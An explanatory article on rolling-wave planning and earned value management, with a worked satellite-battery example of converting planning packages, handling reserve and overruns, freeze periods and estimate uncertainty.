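# Rolling-Wave Planning and Progressive Elaboration in Project Management

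## What rolling-wave planning is and the terms it uses

In rolling-wave planning, a project team plans near-term work in detail and leaves later work in large blocks, each with a scope, dates and a budget but no list of tasks. The team breaks the next blocks into tasks as the work approaches, repeating this at intervals until no blocks remain. Managers use it mostly where a complete plan on the first day would be largely guesswork, as in weapons programs, spacecraft, software and new products.

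Progressive elaboration is the wider practice of adding detail to any part of a plan as more becomes known. The usual wording for both terms comes from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body whose guide and examinations have shaped much of the field's vocabulary. In its *Lexicon of Project Management Terms*, PMI (2024) describes rolling-wave planning as an iterative technique that plans near-term work in detail and future work at a higher level. The entry does not specify how long "near-term" is. The same lexicon describes progressive elaboration as an iterative process of adding detail to the project management plan as more information and more accurate estimates become available.

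Each entry refers to the other without explaining how they relate. O'Reilly's *Q & As for the PMBOK® Guide Sixth Edition*, which covers an earlier edition of PMI's guide, calls rolling-wave planning "a form of progressive elaboration". Other forms don't require dividing the work into near and far. For example, PMI treats refining a rough order of magnitude estimate, an early cost figure with a wide margin of error, as progressive elaboration. In rolling-wave planning, which work gets planned in detail depends largely on how soon it will be done.

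The eighth and current edition of PMI's *PMBOK® Guide* (2025) organizes project management into seven "performance domains", including schedule and scope. Project Management Compass' *Inside PMBOK® 8*, a newsletter series on the new edition, reports that the schedule chapter accepts that a detailed schedule may be impossible at the start, even for predictive projects, which fix scope, time and cost early. According to the newsletter, a growing number of practitioners therefore begin with broad milestones and key activities and refine them as the project unfolds, and rolling-wave planning is a well-known way to do this. The question-and-answer book on the sixth edition had already allowed the technique on both waterfall projects, which run through their phases in sequence, and agile projects, which work in short cycles and revise their requirements as they go.

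### Where the practice came from

US defense contractors used plans with two levels of detail well before articles about waves appeared in PMI's magazine. In 1967 the Department of Defense issued its Cost/Schedule Control Systems Criteria, which set requirements for the management systems of contractors on large programs. Under the criteria, contractors budgeted work in short packages where they could define them, and used larger planning packages for far-term effort they could not yet divide. An industry standard, EIA-748, has since replaced the criteria, but much of the vocabulary survives. The Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions*, a glossary for earned value management, still lists "cost account" as the former name for a control account.

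The idea entered PMI's literature in the 1990s. The 1996 edition of PMI's guide used the phrase "progressively elaborated" to describe how a unique product's characteristics take shape during a project. That June, Knutson (1996), in *Rolling wave approach to project management*, addressed the familiar complaint that a sponsor asks for a ballpark figure before anyone understands the job, and the figure then becomes a commitment.

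Knutson's example is a mountain climber whose sponsor wants to know how long it will take to cross a mountain the climber has never seen. The climber gives an approximation for the whole trip (six to nine weeks, ten to twelve people, $50,000 plus 10 percent) and a detailed plan for only the preparations. The planning horizon is Knutson's term for the period that the detailed plan covers. It can be a number of days, the next phase, or the time until the next milestone or deliverable. At the end of each phase, the climber plans the next one and revises the approximation for the whole trip, which should become more accurate as fewer unknowns remain.

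Githens (2001), in *Manage innovation programs with a rolling wave*, turned this into a procedure, building on a paper he gave at PMI's 1998 symposium. The team first settles its product vision and its approach to uncertainty, then sketches the whole program from the top down and decides how many planning horizons it will need. It details the work of the first horizon from the bottom up and uses "black box" placeholders for later work that it can identify but not yet define. Next it sets the baselines and gets them approved, carries out the first horizon, and replans. Githens makes replanning a separate work package with a fixed date, so that it is scheduled like other work. He compares the program to a boat voyage, in which the number of horizons is the length of the voyage divided by the distance to the horizon, plus a margin. An 18-month program with three-month horizons and a 20 percent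 margin would need about seven.

Githens recommended rolling-wave planning for development work, where the design is uncertain. He warned that it may make deployment projects, such as construction or installation, slower and less efficient. There is little benefit in waiting to list the tasks if the builder already knows them.

Unlike the magazine version, the defense version holds the total budget fixed as detail is added. Knutson's climber revises the total cost and finish date at each horizon, which the sponsor accepts from the start. A defense contractor gives every distant block of work its own budget at the outset, so the total is on record before the details are planned. Adding detail is then supposed to divide up that money, and a contractor that needs more has to use a different procedure.

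### The parts of a plan

The defense version needs more exact terms than Knutson's because its parts have to add up. Suppose a company has a three-year contract to build a weather satellite.

The plan starts from a **work breakdown structure**, which divides the whole scope of the contract into smaller and smaller pieces, such as the satellite, its power system, and the battery in that system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, advises in *EVM Process* that a program should have only one such structure and should also use it for the cost estimate and the schedule. Otherwise nobody can compare the actual cost of a piece of work with its estimated cost.

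A second chart shows the company's departments. The planners set up a **control account** for each piece of the work assigned to a department. The electrical engineering department's work on the power system might be one. Each account has one manager, who is responsible for its scope, schedule and budget and may manage other accounts too. Actual costs are recorded for each account, and the manager compares them with the work done.

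Near-term work inside a control account is planned as **work packages**. Testing the battery cells next month would be a work package, with a start, a finish, a budget and a stated way of measuring progress. GAO gives four to six weeks as a typical length. In earned value management, the term implies that the work is close. PMI uses it more loosely, for work at the lowest level of the breakdown structure at which a team estimates and manages cost and duration, so a work package in PMI's sense could be years away.

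Later work in the same control account goes into **planning packages**. For example, fitting the battery into the satellite next year has a scope, rough dates and a budget, but the manager cannot yet list the tasks. One planning package may cover several months of effort. PMI's lexicon does not define the term. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a contractor cannot claim progress against a planning package, so the manager has to convert it into work packages before the work begins. GAO's *Rolling Wave Planning* defines "rolling wave" as this gradual conversion.

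GAO wants every planning package, however coarse, to be traceable to the work breakdown structure and linked to the activities before and after it. Without those links, nobody could follow the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, which determines the earliest possible finish. When to break a package into smaller activities depends mainly on how soon the work is due to start, but this should happen earlier if the package is on or near the critical path or carries serious risk.

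Some work is too far in the future to assign even to a control account. For example, the company may know that it owes launch support in the third year but not which department will provide it. That work stays in a **summary-level planning package**, above the control accounts, until someone can take responsibility for it. The Department of Defense's definition of a rolling wave covers both the conversion of summary-level planning packages to control accounts and the conversion of planning packages to work packages.

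The budgets of all these packages, spread over the calendar, make up most of the **baseline** (the performance measurement baseline), the approved plan against which the contractor measures its performance every month. The rest is a small amount of undistributed budget, which is money for newly authorized work that has not yet reached a control account. Some of the sources GAO reviewed set a limit of 60 to 90 days for money to remain undistributed. On a graph, the cumulative baseline usually forms an S-shaped curve because spending is slow at first, steady in the middle and slow again near the end.

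**Management reserve** is budget that the program manager keeps outside the baseline for unforeseen work within the contract's scope. If the satellite's battery fails a test and needs a redesign, the manager can release reserve to the relevant control account, and the money then becomes part of the baseline. The manager may not use it to cover an overrun that has already happened. GAO cites research that programs typically set aside 5 to 10 percent, but says this may be too little for some programs and too much for others. The baseline and the reserve together form the contract budget base, and the contractor's fee is added to that.

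Management reserve is easy to confuse with contingency reserve, which PMI defines as time or money for known risks with a planned response. Contingency reserve belongs inside the schedule or cost baseline. For example, a team could set aside contingency reserve from the start for a likely second round of tests, but it would draw on management reserve for an unforeseen redesign.

### Planned value, earned value and actual cost

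A baseline is useful only if managers can compare it with what has happened, and spending alone is a poor measure of progress. For example, a team might have spent $70 of a task's $100 budget by the due date but done only half the work. A manager who looked only at the spending might think the team had saved $30.

Earned value management corrects this by valuing completed work in dollars at its budgeted cost. It uses three quantities, for which the Department of Defense also has longer names.

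| Quantity | Defense name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budgeted cost for work scheduled | Budget of the work due by now | $100 |
| Earned value | Budgeted cost for work performed | Budget of the work actually done | $50 |
| Actual cost | Actual cost of work performed | What the work done has cost | $70 |

Two subtractions then give the state of the task:

- Cost variance = earned value − actual cost = $50 − $70 = −$20
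- Schedule variance = earned value − planned value = $50 − $100 = −$50

The team has spent $20 more than budgeted on the half it has finished, and $50 worth of work is late. The cost performance index is earned value divided by actual cost, here 50/70 or about 0.71, so each dollar spent has bought about 71 cents' worth of planned work. The schedule performance index is earned value divided by planned value, here 0.5. If the second half of the task costs as much as the first, the total will be $140.

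Schedule variance is measured in dollars of work, not days, so it doesn't show how long the missing half will take. When the team finishes, earned value reaches $100 and the variance returns to zero, whether the task was a week late or a year late. Managers therefore need the schedule as well as the earned value figures.

Before the work starts, the manager should also choose how to measure progress. The example credits the team with the percentage of the task it has completed. GAO describes several other methods, and the choice can change the result a good deal. A 0/100 rule gives no credit until the task is complete, so earned value would be zero and the cost variance −$70. GAO confines that rule to work packages planned to start and end within one reporting period, where the distortion does not last long. Another method, level of effort, is for supporting work such as program management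 that has no measurable product. Level-of-effort work earns its budget as time passes. Under this method, the $100 task would have earned the full $100 on its due date with half the work undone, giving a favorable cost variance of $30. GAO's rule of thumb is to look closely at any program with more than 15 percent of its budget in level-of-effort work.

### How far ahead, and who approves

Anyone who plans in waves has to decide how far ahead to plan in detail. If the detailed period is too short, a team can reach its next piece of work before anyone has defined tasks or a measure of progress for it. If the period is too long, the team may detail ill-defined work so early that it needs constant revision. GAO warns against this and notes that more detail does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. It leaves the length of the period to program management, and practice varies widely.

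The other decision is who must approve a change to the plan. Suppose the manager of the $100 task could rewrite its baseline alone on the due date, raising the budget to $140 and moving the finish so that only half the work was due by then. Planned value, earned value and actual cost would then all be $70. Both variances would be zero, although progress and actual cost would not have changed. GAO calls a baseline that continually shifts to match actual spending a "rubber baseline". Defense contractors guard against it partly with a freeze period, typically the current accounting period plus the next, in which changes need specific approval.

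Predictive projects usually put changes through formal change control, often with a board that can approve or reject them. In adaptive projects, where requirements are expected to keep changing, the baseline is reset for each short cycle of work. A product owner (the person accountable for the end product) usually approves changes in these projects without a formal procedure, according to Project Management Compass's summary of the eighth edition's scope chapter.

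Rolling-wave planning complicates the matter because it changes the plan on purpose. A manager who splits a planning package into five work packages with the same total scope, budget and dates has changed the plan but not what the customer agreed to. If the five packages contain work that the original did not, the customer's agreement no longer covers them. PMI calls this scope creep when the added work is uncontrolled and there is no adjustment to time, cost or resources.

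## A defense contract's control account planned in waves

Suppose the company building the weather satellite has a control account for the battery, with a budget of $1.2 million over twelve months. The account's manager can plan the first four months in detail, when the department will choose and test the battery cells and design the battery. The work packages for these months total $400,000. The rest of the budget is in two planning packages: $450,000 for building and testing a trial battery in months 5 to 8, and $350,000 for fitting the flight battery into the satellite in months 9 to 12. Before month 5, the manager has to turn the first planning package into work packages.

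The rules for doing this come from EIA-748, the industry standard that replaced the Pentagon's 1967 criteria. SAE International published the current version, *EIA748E Earned Value Management Systems* (2026), in February. It has 27 guidelines, down from 32. *EIA748 Rev E* (Ugljesa, Olsen and Rodewald, 2025) presented the draft wording of all 27. A comparison by Humphreys & Associates, a consultancy that advises contractors on earned value systems, shows that the published version swapped guidelines 5 and 6 but kept the other numbers.

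The guidelines are explained in an Intent Guide from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), whose committee wrote the standard, and an Interpretation Guide from the Department of Defense. Humphreys & Associates (2025), in an article updated in October 2026, dates the current editions May 2026 and June 24, 2026, respectively, and notes that compliance reviews depend on the Defense Department's guide. The previous edition of the department's guide, *DoD EVMSIG* (2019), interpreted the 32 older guidelines. Much of its reasoning probably still applies, since the consultancy found the requirements generally unchanged.

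### Converting the first planning package

Under guideline 9, the budgets of all the work packages and planning packages in a control account must add up to the account's budget. The manager therefore divides the full $450,000 into $180,000 for assembling the trial battery, $150,000 for building its charging electronics and $120,000 for vibration and temperature tests. Assembly should take the first six weeks, the electronics the next six and the tests the last month.

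The original planning package spread its budget evenly over the four months. The work packages do not:

| | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning package | $112,500 | $112,500 | $112,500 | $112,500 | $450,000 |
| Assembly | $120,000 | $60,000 | – | – | $180,000 |
| Electronics | – | $50,000 | $100,000 | – | $150,000 |
| Tests | – | – | – | $120,000 | $120,000 |
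| All three work packages | $120,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $450,000 |

The total and the end date stay the same, but the planned value of each month changes. Even a conversion that adds no work or money changes the baseline, so it needs to be recorded and approved.

The manager also has to state what kinds of cost each budget covers. The $180,000 for assembly might consist of $110,000 for labor, $60,000 for battery cells and $10,000 for other costs. This breakdown affects when the package can earn value. Under the draft wording of guideline 14, the team cannot claim credit for the cells before they arrive, so placing a large order does not count as progress.

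Guideline 10 requires an objective measure of progress for each work package, and the measure has to suit how the team will do the work. The assembly package could earn part of its labor budget each time the battery passes one of three inspections. The tests start and end in month 8, so GAO's advice would allow the 0/100 rule. The team can measure its progress on all three packages, which rules out level of effort.

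The guidelines leave the choice of who signs each document to the contractor. SAE International describes an earned value management system as something the organization owns and governs through its own policies and procedures. Suppose the satellite company's procedures divide the work like this:

| Step | Who prepares it | Who checks it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and progress measures | Control account manager | Lead engineer, against the planning package's scope | Head of electrical engineering |
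| Dates and links to other work | Scheduler and control account manager | Managers of the connected accounts | Program manager |
| Budgets by month and type of cost | Control account manager | Finance staff, against the $450,000 total | Program manager |
| Authorization to start work | Program planning staff | Control account manager | Program manager |

According to the Department of Defense's 2019 guide, an approved authorization must precede both the planned and the actual start of work. Humphreys & Associates' undated *EVM Cross Reference Checklist* for contractors includes a question about whether they detail planning packages "at the earliest practicable point" before any work begins.

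The customer does not sign any of these documents, because the conversion leaves the contract's scope, budget and dates unchanged. It exercises control through two requirements in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, issued by the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). The government and the contractor must jointly review the baseline within 180 days of the contract award, and again after major changes. On contracts of $100 million or more, the contractor also needs approval before it changes its earned value procedures, unless the government waives this. The customer therefore approves the procedure for converting packages, and the company approves each conversion under that procedure.

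### When the estimate comes to $500,000

If the manager's detailed estimate for months 5 to 8 comes to $500,000 instead of $450,000, the effect on the budget depends on why the estimate went up.

One possibility is that the cell tests have shown that the cells swell when they get hot, so the battery needs a cooling plate that will cost $50,000 to design and fit. The plate is within the contract's scope, because the contract already requires a battery that works in orbit, but nobody had foreseen the need for it. Management reserve is meant for this kind of work. The program manager can release $50,000 from the reserve to a new work package for the plate, which raises the account's budget to $1.25 million. The reserve falls by the same amount, so the contract budget base (the baseline plus the reserve) does not change.

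Alternatively, the work may be the same but assembling the battery may take more hours than the manager had assumed. The budget stays at $450,000 and the forecast rises to $500,000. Under guideline 20, the manager updates the account's estimate at completion, which is the forecast of its total cost, and compares it with the budget. If the rest of the account goes to plan, the estimate is $1.25 million against a budget of $1.2 million, a variance at completion of −$50,000. When the three packages are finished, they will have an earned value of $450,000, an actual cost of $500,000 and a cost performance index of 0.9.

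The company can refuse the manager more budget and still pay the assemblers, because in earned value management a budget is a value for measuring work, and funding is the money that pays for it. A company that raised the budget to match each new estimate would create what GAO calls a rubber baseline. However, when labor or other rates change, the Department of Defense's 2019 guide lets the contractor's own procedures determine whether to reprice work already in the baseline.

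Finally, the customer may have asked for something new, such as an extra test at a lower temperature. This is a change to the contract, and under guideline 24, the contractor must promptly add its scope, schedule and budget to the plan. Negotiations may take months, and until the price is settled, the contractor plans authorized work at its estimated value, here $50,000. The contract budget base rises by that amount, and the company does not have to use its reserve.

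| | Unforeseen work within scope | Same work costs more | Customer adds work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for months 5 to 8 | $500,000 | $450,000 | $500,000 |
| Forecast for months 5 to 8 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Variance at completion | $0 | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Management reserve | Falls by $50,000 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Contract budget base | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises by $50,000 |
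| Who decides on the budget | Program manager | No new budget to approve | Customer |

The team spends $500,000 in all three cases, but only the overrun appears as a variance, so a manager has a reason to describe an overrun as unforeseen work. The Department of Energy's *Establishment and Usage of Management Reserve* (2024), guidance on the same standard, warns that people often misunderstand and misuse the reserve. A useful check is to ask what the team will do that was not in the original plan. A cooling plate is a new item that an engineer can describe and inspect. Extra hours on an assembly job that was always in the plan are an overrun, even if nobody expected them.

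Some cases are harder to classify. If a technician damages a cell and the team has to replace it, the replacement could count as new work or as poor performance of the old work. The company needs to set rules for such cases in its procedures before they arise, because the manager who wants the money also knows the most about the cause.

The overrun can also be hidden at the program level. The older guidelines, listed in full in the Department of Defense's *Policy and Guidance*, required contractors to compare the program's estimate at completion with the baseline. In the draft that Ugljesa and colleagues presented, guideline 23 requires them to compare it with the contract budget base, which includes the reserve. A $50,000 overrun on the battery may therefore produce no program variance as long as $50,000 of reserve remains unspent. The overrun still appears in the account's own forecast,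 which a separate guideline in Revision E now requires managers to keep up to date.

### The kinds of baseline change

Humphreys & Associates explain that Revision E separates three kinds of change to a baseline. Customer-directed changes, such as the extra temperature test, alter the contract and fall under guideline 24. Internal replanning, under guideline 25, changes the plan for remaining work within the contract's existing scope, budget and dates. Converting the planning package and releasing reserve for the cooling plate are both internal replanning. Formal reprogramming, under guideline 27, is for a program that can no longer meet its contract budget or dates.

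An overrun changes the forecast but not the baseline, so it does not belong to any of the three. Managers can still use the old plan to measure how far the work has departed from what the customer agreed to, though the manager of a troubled account may feel that a plan nobody expects to meet is useless and should be replaced. The forecast shows what to expect.

When replanning internally, the contractor has to document the change and reconcile the new figures with the old. In the battery account, the record would show that three work packages worth $450,000 in total replaced a $450,000 planning package with the same scope. For the cooling plate, it would also show that $50,000 moved from the reserve into the account to cover new work. Someone reading the record a year later could see why the account had grown from $1.2 million to $1.25 million.

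### Why budget stays with its scope

The manager could also find $50,000 inside the account. The last planning package holds $350,000 for fitting the flight battery, which won't start until month 9. If the manager moved $50,000 of this budget forward without moving any work, the trial battery would have $500,000 and the fitting work $300,000. The account would still total $1.2 million, so a check of the total would not reveal the transfer.

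Suppose the overrun on assembly happens as expected, the first four months cost exactly $400,000, and all the work due by the end of month 8 is complete. The account's figures at that point would be:

| | Budget left in place | $50,000 moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| Earned value | $850,000 | $900,000 |
| Actual cost | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Cost variance | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Cost performance index | 0.94 | 1.00 |
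| Forecast if this efficiency continues | $1.27 million | $1.2 million |

The forecast in the last row is the account's budget divided by its cost performance index. Without the transfer, the program manager would know by month 8 at the latest that the account was running over budget, and could look for savings or check whether the fitting work had the same problem. With the transfer, the account would appear to be on budget until the fitting work cost $350,000 against a budget of $300,000. The overrun would be the same size but would show up as much as four months later, in work that had gone as planned.

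The Department of Defense's 2019 guide prohibits this for far-term work held above the control accounts. The contractor must tie each budget to its intended work and may not use it "to perform other scopes of work". The same reasoning applies to a planning package inside an account. Distant work is an easy source of money because no one is doing it yet or has planned it well enough to notice the shortage.

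A manager may move budget if the scope goes with it. Suppose the fitting work includes $50,000 for making a set of cables, and the team decides to make them in month 7 to use on the trial battery. The manager can then move the task and its $50,000 to the trial battery work, raising that budget to $500,000. The team has to produce the cables to earn the additional value.

A contractor can get the same misleading result without a transfer by front-loading, which means giving early work too much budget in the original plan. If the plan had allowed $500,000 for the trial battery and $300,000 for the fitting work, months 5 to 8 would have looked fine from the start. The 2019 guide warns about front-loading and advises contractors to check that each account's budget matches the effort its scope requires. The customer can look for front-loading at the joint baseline review, but it is hard to judge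 whether a planning package has enough budget when nobody has listed its tasks.

### The freeze period

Managers can also hide a delay by changing when the work is due. Suppose assembly takes until the end of month 6, two weeks longer than planned, and costs $230,000. The team has not started the electronics. For the trial battery, the figures are:

- Planned value: $230,000 ($120,000 for month 5 and $110,000 for month 6)
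- Earned value: $180,000
- Actual cost: $230,000

Spending matches the plan, but the team has done $50,000 less work than planned, so the schedule variance is −$50,000. In the last week of the month, the manager could change the baseline so that the electronics start in month 7. Planned value would drop to $180,000 and the schedule variance would be zero. If the manager did the same every month, the account would not show a delay until there were no later months to move work into.

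The freeze period prevents this. In month 6, the baseline for months 6 and 7 is fixed, so the delay appears in the report. Guideline 18 requires the contractor to identify significant variances at least monthly and give the reasons for them, so the manager has to explain the late assembly.

The team can still reschedule its work after the baseline is frozen. Under the Department of Defense's 2019 guide, the schedule should contain baseline, forecast and actual dates. The manager can change the forecast start of the electronics to month 7 as soon as the delay is clear, and other departments can plan around the new date. The baseline date stays in the middle of month 6 so that everyone can see the difference.

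The freeze also sets a deadline for converting planning packages, though a program can choose to plan further ahead. In month 3, only months 3 and 4 are frozen, so the manager can still replace the planning package's $112,500 for month 5 with the work package's $120,000. In month 4, the freeze extends to month 5, and the same conversion would need an exception. A manager who leaves the conversion until the work is about to start will either break the freeze or begin work without a detailed plan.

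None of the 27 guidelines in the draft mentions a freeze period. The term comes from the interpretation of the guidelines and from contractors' own procedures, and people have disagreed about what it means. In January 2015, PARCA (2015), the Pentagon office then in charge of earned value policy, listed the definition of the term among the points under discussion with industry. A longer freeze makes manipulation harder, but it also means that plans everyone knows are wrong stay in the baseline longer. Managers then have to spend time explaining reported variances that reveal nothing new.

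### Changes to past months

A retroactive change alters figures that the contractor has already reported. After assembly is finished, for example, the manager could raise its budget from $180,000 to its actual cost of $230,000. Earned value would rise to $230,000, and the cost variance of −$50,000 would disappear. Anyone using past performance to forecast the rest of the program would be working from false figures.

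Guideline 26 requires contractors to control retroactive changes and limits the reasons for them. The draft wording allows contractors to correct errors, make routine accounting adjustments and reflect changes that the customer or management has directed. If the accounting department charged a $20,000 bill for battery cells to the wrong account, the company should correct both accounts, even though this changes last month's actual costs.

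The older version of the rule, guideline 30 on the Department of Defense's list, also allowed changes "to improve the baseline integrity and accuracy of performance measurement data", a phrase managers could apply to almost any convenient revision. The draft of Revision E omits the phrase but specifically allows a single point adjustment, in which a contractor resets accumulated variances at one date, as a directed change. The draft leaves less room for retroactive changes, but "management directed" could still cover many of them if a company's managers do not apply the term strictly.

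A 2022 NDIA training presentation listed frequent replanning, changes to the current period, retroactive changes and misuse of management reserve among the main weaknesses of earned value systems, but gave no figures for how often each occurs.

### Checking that contractors comply

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) checks contractors' earned value systems for the Pentagon, partly by running a set of tests on their data. It has cut these to 60 standard tests, 10 conditional tests and 72 low-priority tests, according to Humphreys & Associates' *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)*. Software can run many of them automatically. According to another 2022 presentation from NDIA, more of the tests give valid results if the contractor supplies data for each work package.

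A program can check several of the rules in the battery example. It can add up the package budgets and compare them with the account's $1.2 million. It can find a planning package with earned value or actual costs, which would mean that the team started work before anyone had planned it in detail. It can also compare this month's figures for past and frozen periods with last month's. But the numbers don't show whether the $50,000 from the reserve paid for a cooling plate or an overrun, or whether the budget for the fitting work is still enough, so someone has to read the scope descriptions and talk to the manager.

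The consequences of breaking a guideline depend on which one it is. The Department of War's rules classify 16 of the 32 guidelines as high-risk. If a reviewer finds a material weakness (one that could plausibly let a significant misstatement through) and the contractor doesn't correct it, the contracting officer must disapprove the system if the weakness involves a high-risk guideline. Otherwise, the officer can decide whether to disapprove it. Disapproval can lead the government to withhold payments.

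These rules took effect on February 1, 2026, about two weeks before the date of Revision E, and still use the old guideline numbers. Their high-risk list includes guidelines 28, 30 and 32, although the current standard ends at 27. Under the old numbering, the list includes planning packages, customer-directed changes, retroactive changes and the documentation of baseline changes, but not management reserve, despite its record of misuse.

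### Which contracts the rules cover

Most government contracts are too small for these rules or of the wrong type. Under the Department of War's rules, coverage depends on the contract's value and on how the government pays for the work:

| Contract | Earned value requirement |
|---|---|
| Cost or incentive, $100 million or more | The system must follow EIA-748, and the government must have formally determined that it does |
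| Cost or incentive, $50 million to just under $100 million | The system must follow EIA-748, without a formal determination |
| Cost or incentive, under $50 million | Optional, depending on risk and a cost-benefit analysis |
| Firm-fixed-price, any value | Discouraged, and only with a waiver |
| Primarily for software | Exempt |

In a cost contract, the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, and in an incentive contract, the contractor's profit depends on how well it meets cost or other targets. If the weather satellite were a $150 million cost contract, the company would need a formally accepted system, and the $1.2 million battery account would be less than 1 percent of the contract's value. The lower threshold rose from $20 million to $50 million, so contracts between those amounts no longer have to follow the standard. Humphreys & Associates notes that NASA has aligned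 its thresholds with the Pentagon's.

The government's growing preference for fixed prices could reduce coverage further. Executive Order 14402 of April 30, 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default across the executive branch, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Officials must justify any other type in writing and, for defense contracts above $100 million, generally need the agency head's approval. Under a firm fixed price, the contractor pays for an overrun like the one on the battery, so the government has less reason to ask for monthly figures.

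The effect may be small on large development programs, where planning in waves is most useful, because research and preproduction development for major systems do not need the additional approval. A fixed-price contract can also include an incentive, with the two sides sharing savings and overruns up to a limit. Such a contract would satisfy the order and still be an incentive contract under the earned value rules.

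### The cost of compliance

Contractors have long complained that these systems cost too much. The consultancy Humphreys & Associates partly agrees, saying that companies often try to prove compliance by collecting data in too much detail and adding restrictive internal rules, which makes the system painful to use. Customers then see little value in it and do not want to pay for it.

The Pentagon has also acted on the complaint in a memorandum of September 14, 2026, which Holland & Knight summarize. It aims to reduce accounting, audit and business-system burdens unique to government work. Officials now need a written finding of a specific, material risk before they begin a discretionary review of a contractor's business systems. The department also plans to accept certification by independent accounting firms in place of some of its own reviews. Defense rules treat earned value systems as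 business systems, so contractors may also see fewer reviews of their earned value systems.

Humphreys & Associates replies that a well-run system pays for itself, because managers who use current data can deal with problems early and a customer who trusts the data has less need for expensive oversight. This is plausible, but the consultancy sells help with earned value systems, and its article gives no figures for what compliance costs or saves.

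Much of the cost depends on how finely a company divides its work. The battery manager could have split the $450,000 planning package into 15 work packages of $30,000 instead of three larger ones. Each would have needed its own scope, dates, budget and measure of progress, and the team would have had five times as many packages to track. The smaller packages would have made the $50,000 overrun on assembly only slightly easier to see. SAE International recommends matching the level of detail to the program's risk and uncertainty, and considers the full set of guidelines suitable for large, complex or high-risk programs.

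## Estimate accuracy, the cone of uncertainty and the Landmark Graphics data

At the start of the satellite contract, the battery manager left $800,000 of the $1.2 million budget in planning packages. The usual reason for planning later work so coarsely is that early estimates are too uncertain to support detail.

*Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Gruschke and Jørgensen, cites a review of surveys in which software projects took on average 30 to 40 percent more effort than estimated, with no improvement over 10 to 20 years. Part of the case for rolling-wave planning is that estimates get better as a project advances, which an average overrun does not show. People who make this case usually point to a diagram called the cone of uncertainty.

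### Boehm's curve and McConnell's version

Barry Boehm, a software engineer known for his work on cost models, published the diagram in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The diagram shows early estimates falling between a quarter of the outcome and four times the outcome, with the range narrowing as the project proceeds. Steve McConnell, founder of the consultancy Construx, popularized it in a 1996 book.

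McConnell (2010), in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, gives the range at each milestone as a multiple of the project's final scope, which can mean its effort, cost or features:

| Milestone | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| Approved product definition | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Requirements complete | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
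| User interface design complete | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Software complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a project that will take 12 months, a skilled estimator might therefore estimate anything from three months to four years at the initial concept stage. Once the user interface design is complete, the range is about 10 to 15 months. McConnell puts that milestone about 30 percent of the way through the schedule and advises organizations not to make firm commitments before then.

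Early estimates can vary widely because they depend on judgment. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) describes a 1965 model that estimated effort from a program's size and complexity. If an estimator rated a 10,000-instruction program more complex than 80 percent of the programs in the model's sample, the estimate was about 7 person-months per 1,000 instructions, or 70 in total. A rating of 60 percent would cut that roughly in half. The rating was a matter of opinion, so two competent estimators could differ by a factor of two without either making a mistake.

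According to McConnell, the estimate varies because the project can still turn out in many ways, so spending another week on the estimate does not help. The range narrows when the team makes decisions about the product, including what to leave out, and widens again if the team later redefines the product.

### Estimate classes in cost engineering

Cost engineers also link accuracy to how well a team has defined the work. For process plants such as chemical works, the *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) from the professional association AACE International matches the stages of estimating to the maturity of the project's scope definition.

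There are five classes, from Class 5, the least defined, to Class 1, the most defined. Alberta Infrastructure, a Canadian provincial ministry, uses a standard based mainly on AACE's practices and expects estimates to become more detailed and accurate as the design progresses. Class 5 estimates are for screening concepts and feasibility studies. The engineering trade site EPCLand gives their expected accuracy as −50 to +100 percent, so a plant with a Class 5 estimate of $10 million could cost between $5 million and $20 million. This range matches the second row of McConnell's table and is much narrower than the first, although chemical plants and software may differ too much for a close comparison.

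The classes depend on how well a project is defined, so a project that has run for a year without settling its design could still have only a Class 5 estimate. AACE International also classifies schedules this way, and advises that a project's schedule and cost estimate be in the same class.

A rolling-wave plan complicates this because some of its parts are defined in more detail than others. In the battery account, the estimate for next month's cell tests might be close to Class 1, while the $350,000 for fitting the flight battery might be near Class 5. If the manager gave the whole $1.2 million a single class, a reader could not tell that most of the uncertainty was in the later work.

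### Where the cone's numbers came from

Laurent Bossavit used to draw the cone when he taught agile planning, and assumed Boehm had plotted it from project records. In *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter on Leanpub, he describes buying Boehm's 1981 book and finding a footnote he had missed. In it, Boehm wrote that the ranges were "determined subjectively" and were meant as 80 percent confidence limits. Boehm thus judged that about one early estimate in five would miss by more than a factor of four.

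Later writers treated this judgment as data. Bossavit found that Luiz Laranjeira, in a 1990 paper, described Boehm's curve as empirically validated and cited the same part of the book. Laranjeira then fitted an exponential curve to it and calculated how much design work a team would need to reach a given accuracy. McConnell cited Laranjeira's paper in his 1996 book as research suggesting that accuracy depends on how far a team has refined the software's definition, and in a 2010 paper he repeated the claim as a research finding without naming a study.

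Boehm's judgment may still have been good, since he had spent years collecting data on software costs. But all three publications rely on that judgment, so they are not independent evidence. Construx now advertises a webinar, *The Cone of Uncertainty*, with an "updated empirical basis" for the cone, but the announcement gives no figures.

Bossavit also objects to the cone's symmetry, which implies that an early estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Software projects finish late much more often than early, and the average overrun of 30 to 40 percent suggests he is right.

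### Little's study

Todd Little worked at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. His conference talk, *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, describes more than one hundred projects that developed software for sale. He compared the project managers' estimates, taken from their status reports, with how long the projects took.

Derek Jones, who has replotted the data, counts 121 completed projects and 882 estimates, or about seven per project. His blog post *Multiple estimates for the same project* (Shape of Code, 2021) says that Landmark's managers reported weekly and changed an estimate when the core team agreed on a new one. The company therefore updated its forecasts fairly often, as rolling-wave planning requires.

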